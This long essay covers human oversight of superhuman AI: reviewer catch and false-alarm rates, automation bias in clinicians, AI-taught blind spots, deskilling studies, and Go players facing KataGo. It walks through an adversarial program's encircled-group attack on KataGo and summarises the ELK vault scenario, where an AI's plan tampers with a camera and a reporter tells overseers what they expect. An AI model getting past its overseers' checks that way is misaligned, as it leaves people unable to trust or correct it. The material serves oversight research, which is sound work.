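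Measuring how well people catch errors requires both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on ten dimensions, first alone and then with an AI's scores visible. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points, using only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. They measured the catch rate on 26 planted errors and the false-alarm rate on 80 correct scores.

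False alarms matter most with an AI that is nearly always right. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and its reviewers catch half the errors but object to 10% of the correct outputs. They would catch five errors and raise 99 false alarms, so about 95% of their objections would be mistaken. People who oversee a superhuman AI therefore need to recognize its correct outputs almost as much as its errors.

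### Training the reviewers

One kind of training teaches people where a particular AI tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

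Suppose a model makes 50 errors on a maths test, 20 of them on linear equations, where it also gets 40 questions right. For linear equations, the coverage is 40% (20 of the 50 errors) and the error ratio is 0.5 (20 wrong to 40 right). A reviewer who learned to distrust the model on linear equations would be on guard for those 20 errors, but would also distrust the 40 correct answers.

An earlier team had taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, but the teaching did not make them more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues reply that a person can know the model will fail and still not know the answer. So they asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

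The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from having already thought about them. The teaching also made participants worse at anticipating failures on some topics. They anticipated 12% of failures on moral scenarios, down from 64%, but 87% on general facts, up from 13%. Stringham and colleagues think participants matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

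This kind of training may also lose value as models improve. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but developers would plausibly first fix the failures that are common and easy to describe.

General training in AI literacy hasn't been enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations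 for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Reviewers also need a reason to use what they know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

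### Experts and novices

Professional experience seems to protect people from AI errors better than a course does, but it takes much longer to gain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. Steinbach (2025) found that mathematics learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong AI feedback.

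Experts may ignore the AI more often, which would protect them from its errors but also lose them its good advice. The radiographers trusted it less than the students did. But a study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, suggests that experience also helps people tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. Its index of how far wrong advice misled people was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. A value above 1 means that the AI drew people towards the wrong diagnosis. A second index, of how strongly people held to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, was also lower for the experienced doctors, at 0.68 compared with 1.1. It should have been higher if they had just been ignoring the AI.

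Comparing people's accuracy when an AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong can exaggerate the AI's influence on them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when their decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that difference may be due to the cases, since a child who is hard for the aid to diagnose may also be hard for a clinician.

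*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI, which separates the errors they made only with the AI from those they also made without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those. The pathologist had been right without the AI in only 12 of the 93 cases and had already been wrong in the other 81.

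Most of these errors therefore got through because the pathologists couldn't recognise them, not because they gave up a correct opinion. Teaching is supposed to close this gap in oversight capability, but that is difficult for this AI because it gets these same cases wrong itself.

Deference matters more in other tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. An AI's advice led them to change their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates worse.

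### Help without lasting learning

An AI can also help an overseer with the case at hand, for example by citing sources or criticising another AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study was not designed to make them better at working alone.

The physicians also rated whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer for the model's correct one (77% of the time, versus 34% when they thought none did). But they were also far less likely to keep a correct answer when the model was wrong (35% versus 92%). The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to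 think the sources supported it.

AI critiques have a similar weakness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. The human's were correct 92.3% of the time, so roughly one in six of the AI criticisms was wrong. An editor without the expertise to review a paper may struggle to tell which criticisms are wrong.

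Debate between AI systems is meant to expose an AI's errors to a human judge. The judge might learn something by following many debates, but the method doesn't depend on the judge learning. Without the debaters, the judge may be no more competent than before.

### When the AI is also the teacher

If the AI under review also taught the overseer, the overseer can come to believe the AI's mistakes, and both will then miss the same kind of error.

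Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, 40 of which are in its blind spot. An untaught overseer catches 30% of the errors both inside and outside the blind spot. An overseer taught by the AI catches 80% of the 60 errors outside the blind spot but none of the 40 inside it.

| Overseer | Other errors caught (of 60) | Blind-spot errors caught (of 40) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 18 | 12 | 30 |
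| Taught by the AI | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| One of each | at least 48 | 12 | at least 60 |

Teaching raises the total from 30 to 48, but the 12 blind-spot catches vanish. More generally, let *b* be the share of errors in the blind spot, *u* the untaught overseer's catch rate and *t* the taught overseer's catch rate outside the blind spot. Teaching increases the total as long as

*t*(1 − *b*) > *u*

With the rates in the example, the taught overseer catches more errors as long as the blind spot contains less than 62.5% of them. This treats all errors as equally harmful. If a blind-spot error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as any other, the untaught overseer prevents more harm despite catching fewer errors.

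Examiners could easily miss this loss if they use the AI's answers as the key, because the 40 blind-spot errors then count as correct. The taught overseer scores 80% on the remaining errors and the untaught one 30%, so the gain appears to be 50 percentage points when it is really 18. Schut and colleagues used such a key in their test of the grandmasters.

The last row of the table suggests that an easy precaution is to keep some reviewers whom the AI hasn't taught and let any reviewer, taught or not, raise an alarm. This would also produce more false alarms.

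People can adopt an AI's errors without being deliberately taught them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated diagnostic task with a biased AI, then repeated its errors when they later did the task alone. The task was to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells predominated. People could do this well unaided, so they had adopted errors they were able to see.

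Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested in three experiments whether warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI. Participants classified 60 images with a biased AI and then 25 alone. Telling them that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced this bias more than telling them that 80% were correct, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But people who had received the warning and the AI's support still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

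People new to a subject may find it harder to avoid picking up an AI's errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Tiffany Li and colleagues, in which 177 people learned introductory statistics with a chatbot that made deliberate errors. Learners could use a textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems, but had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. On practice problems where they met errors, their accuracy was 25–30%, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made none. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for a beginner. Li suggests that students learn the basics before they use the chatbot. The same advice would suit overseers, who could learn from people or textbooks before they learn from the AI.

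Forecasting provides a counterexample. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation was 0.87 for human forecasts made before ChatGPT came out and −0.28 for later ones. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the correlation should have risen. The paper concludes that the models picked up human biases from their training data. One possible explanation for the later drop is that forecasters learned to correct for the models' biases.

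The finding also complicates the invented example, because an untaught overseer may be prone to any mistakes the model learned from human writing. The overseer would then catch fewer than 12 of the 40. Teaching would cause fewer of those catches to be lost, but keeping an untaught reviewer would also help less. AlphaZero trained without human games, so its blind spots are less likely to match those of its human opponents.

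### KataGo's encircled groups

KataGo, a superhuman Go AI that people also use as a teacher, turned out to have a blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program lost to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

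The program got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around another group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information around the ring, counts the same open points several times, and so overestimates the group's safety.

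People could understand the weakness once the program had found it. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. The player had learned from one AI how to exploit another's errors. The first AI's developers had built it to find KataGo's faults, so there was no reason for it to have the same faults.

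KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Players hadn't necessarily inherited it, since the adversary won through KataGo's making mistakes that a human would avoid. They may never have had a chance to notice it, because such rings are very uncommon in normal play and studying KataGo's preferred moves won't produce many more. An overseer may therefore miss an error that would be obvious on sight, because it rarely appears in ordinary use.

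Players are more likely to inherit engines' mistakes in complicated openings. Wang and colleagues report that engines struggled with some variations of the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence that requires unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. KataGo's developers dealt with this by adding a large collection of variations to its training, but other engines still played some of them poorly. Players memorise openings from engines, so some may have memorised these mistakes too, though nobody seems to have checked.

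The weakness with encircled groups took longer to repair. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained it. This stopped the original attacking program almost completely, but after further training the program won 47% of its games against a repaired version using enough search to play at a superhuman level. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports successful attacks on versions from December 2023 and May 2024, including one that exploited a different weakness.

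The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in an interview that the most obvious attacks no longer worked by 2026. Morse believes many other weaknesses remain but are harder for people to understand. The weakness involving encircled groups became famous partly because it was easy to grasp.

Top professionals also dispute individual recommendations. Morse recalls that Shin Jin-seo, in commentaries on his own championship games, sometimes called a move recommended by KataGo an error and named a different move as correct. Shin has learned a great deal from engines, so an expert taught by AI can evidently still disagree with it. Morse's recollection doesn't show how often Shin is right. To find out, researchers could collect the disputed positions and have KataGo analyse them with far more search than usual, or have strong engines play out both moves many times. They would also need to count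 the times he rejected a good recommendation.

Weaker players seem to have done the opposite. Morse says they have become far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees with it.

### Finding what the teacher misses

A second AI teacher helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. If it shares 30 of the 40 blind-spot errors in the invented example, it can warn the overseer about at most ten. In Go, people have used the weakness with encircled groups to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. A player who checked KataGo's evaluation against one of the other engines could easily have received the same wrong answer twice.

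Language models can also agree on a mistake. *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level proofs, found that different models sometimes independently take the same invalid shortcut, which creates "a false sense of consensus". Agreement is stronger evidence if the teachers learned from different data or by different methods.

Outside ground truth is better because it doesn't depend on any model's opinion. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that worked but broke an industry convention. One function calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. Another estimated interest rates between known values by the wrong method, and in all five attempts the AI reviewer raised an irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the function correct. Nothing in the code revealed the mistake, so a reviewer had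 to know the convention or have a written specification to compare the code with.

Lessons can also be checked against evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A hospital could train radiologists on scans with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and use the AI only to select instructive cases and explain them. If the AI taught something false, the biopsy results would contradict it. This is harder for long-term plans or policy advice, where the outcome may come too late or never show whether the advice was good.

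Overseers can also search deliberately for disagreement. A program trained to look for weaknesses found the one in KataGo that years of ordinary use hadn't exposed. A less expensive method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as the experts in *EduPanel* did in the first round. If they see the AI's answer first, many disagreements may never surface. Each disagreement is a possible error by the reviewer or the AI, and the organisation can settle the important ones by running an experiment or waiting for the outcome.

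KataGo's users already catch some of its errors. Morse says they collect positions it misreads so that the developers can train it on them. Strong players also test their own theories about a move against KataGo's score. But if a player always accepts the score, these tests will correct only the player's errors, not KataGo's.

### Whether teaching has to work in the worst case

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, considers whether AI could teach people enough to oversee even a much more capable system. It concludes that teaching may fail in the worst case.

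"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans put a fake diamond in front of the camera or tamper with the picture. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the viewers can't see it. The goal is to train a "reporter", an addition to the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

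People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the AI has worked out into human terms. The other, called the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the person is wrong, which is when the reporter matters most.

One proposed strategy is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding. Better-informed people could label harder cases, which a reporter that imitated their earlier, less informed judgement would get wrong. Training would then favour the honest translator, at least until the reporter learned to imitate the better-informed people instead.

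Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent only has to improve predictions, while science, in their broad sense, changes what people believe through steps they understand. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI. If explanation costs much more than prediction, people will still lack some of the AI's knowledge when the budget runs out. The AI could then tamper with the camera in a way that even the best-taught person wouldn't recognise, and a reporter that imitates this person would say that the diamond is safe.

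Christiano and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop another.

"Microscope AI" is a more hopeful idea, which Evan Hubinger described in 2019 in an account of the views of Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Developers would train a network to make predictions but wouldn't let it act. They would examine its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Extracting concepts from AlphaZero is a small example. Microscope AI would avoid some of the danger of handing decisions to a machine, but it works only if people can extract enough knowledge to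 decide without it.

The counterexample about science doesn't rule this out. It concerns how much work it takes to discover knowledge through steps people understand, while a microscope would start from a network that already contains the knowledge. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They compare studying such a network to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe, which people might learn to read much faster than they could have discovered the universe's rules. But the network may not use familiar concepts such as "diamond", and they want a procedure that would identify the right translation for any network, not just a readable one.

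One reply to the worst-case argument is that average-case success may be enough. Doctors and engineers rely on many checks that could conceivably fail, and an overseer who catches 48 errors out of 100 is better than one who catches 30. Researchers can also measure average performance on real systems, but they can't test every possible network.

The strength of this reply depends on where the errors come from. The average catch rate is a good guide if the errors are accidents and future ones resemble those in the test, but a poor one if something selects for errors that pass review. This can happen even if the AI in the vault has no intention to deceive, because people choose whichever plan looks best, and a plan that fools the camera can look perfect. In the invented example, selection could move all 100 errors into the blind spot, where the taught overseer would catch none and the untaught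 one would still catch 30. KataGo's average play was far better than any human's, but it lost almost every game to an opponent that had trained on its mistakes.

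## When using AI lowers the skill needed to check it

An overseer can become worse at catching an AI's errors without learning anything false from the AI. People build skill by attempting a task, getting parts of it wrong and working out why. A tool that supplies the answer removes these steps, while the finished work looks as good as before or better. The same tool can build skill if people use it to find out why their own attempt failed. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, calls the first kind of use "substitute" and the second "complement".

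The damage also depends on how skilled someone was before using AI. Beginners may never acquire the skill. Yao cites a precedent from robotic surgery, where the expert controlled the procedure from a console, trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Experts may lose a skill they already have, as Bainbridge expected plant operators to. There is good evidence that beginners learn less when an AI does the work for them, but much weaker evidence that experts lose skill.

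### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, by completing two exercises. They randomly chose half of the programmers to have an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both exercises. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

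The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. Everyone with AI completed the second exercise, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on it, so the group without AI learned more despite finishing less work.

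The difference was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. These questions were the part of the quiz closest to reviewing AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI did better because they had more practice debugging. They encountered a median of three errors during the exercises, compared with one in the AI group. Many errors were just mistyped names, but people could learn how Trio works by fixing some of the others. For example, Python shows a warning if a programmer calls an asynchronous function but forgets to wait for its result, and fixing that requires understanding how such functions run.

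Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
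| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These 24 people averaged 51%, which puts the group without AI at around 66%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may have chosen more effective ways to use it. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand did about as well as those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it.

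Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the popular reading that Shen and Tamkin's paper proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The AI users were slightly faster on average. They failed to learn something new in a session of about an hour, which is different from losing an ability they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people even less to do.

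### Better practice and worse tests

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in high school mathematics that shows how misleading assisted work can be. According to Yao's summary, students with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in exams without AI. A tutoring version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss in exams. Liu, Christian and colleagues are more cautious in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), saying that the tutoring version partly mitigated the harm.

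A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have considered the plain chatbot a success. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use generally have this problem, because they show people using existing skills but reveal much less about whether people are forming new ones.

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some participants could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

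Part of that gap came from the experiment's design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had got their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The AI group still did worse, but the gap was smaller (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of questions correctly and the others 89%.

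Adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, but the AI group had less practice just before the test and may also have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without AI feels harder. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. An overseer in the same frame of mind might not bother to check an AI's work, even if they were able to.

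In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI, and the 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%. Since those 37 people didn't use the AI, it can't be the reason they did so much better than the group that never had it. They were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy questions at the start didn't detect. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so their scores don't establish that hints are harmless. The school experiment is better evidence for hints because the researchers, not the students, decided which version each student used.

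*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which may be the most famous study in this area, recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. Its subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues list it, along with Shen and Tamkin's experiment, among the studies limited to small samples. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of skill. It may be lower during an assisted task just because the person has less to do, as with a calculator, so a better test of skill is how well they write later without help.

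### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether experts lose skill after working with AI. The study followed 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they used it only on randomly chosen days.

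The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. But the colonoscopy study compared two periods, and the arrival of AI wasn't the only change between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. For instance, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity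 for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and the new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

The later examinations with AI add to this doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than what the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think this could mean that trials exaggerate the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen with or without AI.

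The rate also fell unevenly. Among the five female endoscopists, it dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

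Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had been practising medicine for an average of almost 28 years, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing polyps out and searched less actively on days without it. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped show whether this happened.

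Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away completely. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely here.

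Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss would have disappeared once they stopped using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors had never relied on AI much. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and its sound signal disturbed some of them.

The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while the AI was on, and the researchers had expected them to keep this gain. Without the AI, their rate was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between the patients it was no better than at the start, so the AI had helped them without teaching them. It may even have held them back, since ordinary experience over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have made up for a loss of skill.

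Two other studies are more encouraging. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports on 53 endoscopists over three years. Those who already found many adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and those who found fewer showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. However, that study included only six endoscopists, and neither study was randomised.

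### Cases where people learned more

AI can also improve what people can do without it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 participants, people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains, but the difference could be due to chance. For someone studying alone, the realistic alternative to AI help is often no help at all.

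Some people also learn from AI at work. Yao describes a call centre where staff handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they started using it.

In another experiment that Yao describes, patent lawyers drafted documents with AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers outperformed a comparison group that had not used AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but they had more good scores and more poor ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that some juniors learned faster with AI while others relied on it instead of learning. An organisation that wants competent reviewers needs to know which juniors are in each group, and average scores don't show that.

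Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved slightly less, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no significant link. In one of these contests, recent entrants whose practice showed a larger increase in these signs did somewhat better.

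Yao concludes that the elite programmers practised with AI while many others let it replace their practice. But the traces are ambiguous, because a programmer who is improving without AI also solves more problems at the first attempt, and that improvement could explain the good contest results. Yao did find a weaker link among people who had started before AI tools came out, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

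### Passive and active study in Go

Go players were using superhuman engines before most people used chatbots, and their accounts illustrate both kinds of use. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that some players look at the engine's answer first, and then can't come up with a question. Morse instead learned by guessing after a game which move had been the mistake, thinking of an alternative, and trying it next time without knowing whether it was better. A beginner with KataGo can skip the guess and look up the correct move. Morse thinks this habit of treating the game as if it had an answer sheet makes weaker players overconfident in KataGo.

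Players can also overestimate what they have learned. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* describes an online meeting with an old acquaintance who had reached the server's highest rank and explained in detail how he had improved by studying with AI. His games showed that he was using an engine in every one of them. It also describes encounters with many cheaters who seem to believe that they are still choosing their own moves and learning from them, when they nearly always play the engine's first choice. This is one person's impression, and cheaters have an obvious reason to say they are improving. But honest users can misjudge themselves too. Yao cites experiments in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported more confidence, even after the AI had been wrong.

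Morse makes a prediction and then tests it with KataGo. For example, Morse might expect a sequence to gain half a point, enter it, and find that KataGo rates it three points worse. Morse then tries to work out why and revises the theory. A player who just reads KataGo's recommended move gets the same information but has no prediction to compare it with.

### What protects the skill

The best-supported safeguard is to give hints instead of answers, because the school experiment tested it by random assignment. However, *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of students programming with AI, found that the AI's replies often combined an explanation, feedback and the solution in one message, so a student who wants only a hint may see the answer anyway. The tool therefore has to withhold the answer, as the mentoring system in *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* was required to do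 while it helped students manage their own learning.

Attempting the task before seeing the AI's answer makes sense given Shen and Tamkin's observations about errors and debugging, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to do so. The highest scores in the Trio study came from the two people who had the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood the code. This suggests that what someone does with an answer may matter as much as when they see it, though two people are too few to show much.

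It is also unclear how much unaided practice people need to keep their skills. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If AI did make them worse, working without it about half the time wasn't enough to prevent that.

Few of these studies included a delayed test, which would show whether learning lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the harm they found might have worn off within hours. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse, and the effect lasted. Tests without AI also need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings.

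Overseers can lose practice at forming their own judgements, because reviewing an AI's work means starting from its answer. A better AI can make this worse. Yao cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool stopped paying attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. Overseers can regain some of the lost practice by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's, which also helps to expose disagreements. Their judgement will usually be worse than a superhuman AI's, but it can still be useful to them. In Morse's example, the guess was off by three and a half points, and Morse learned from that error.

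## How far the best Go player still is from the machine

A handicap can show how far a human is behind a machine that wins every even game. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He lost the first game and won the other two.

### The conditions

Shin played Black and started each game with two stones on the board. KataGo made the next move and received only half a point of komi. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that this handicap gives Black a lead of about 18 points.

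Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move throughout. According to the Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Morse says the organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off. To train this mode, KataGo's developers had two copies play each other, with one allowed to simulate more positions per move. That copy learned aggressive moves that an opponent with less search tends to answer wrongly. With the mode off, KataGo chooses its moves as if Shin were as strong as it is, so it is less likely to play moves that work only against a weaker player. However, Morse found that setting hard to reconcile with move 3 of the first game, a distant approach to a corner that KataGo should almost never play with the mode off.

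That move also upset Shin. He said afterwards that it had made all his preparation worthless, and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. By Morse's account, Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit him. He defended too much, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. A slight mistake on move 90 meant he had to kill a group of white stones there, and he failed.

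In the second game he changed his approach and chose the very long Flying Dagger sequence, to use up as much of the board as possible while he was still ahead, according to the same newspaper's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse says Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo itself. KataGo attacked hard in the middle game, but Shin survived and won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided large fights and won by 11.5.

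### Points lost

The final margins show roughly how many points KataGo gained on Shin in each game:

net loss = head start − final lead

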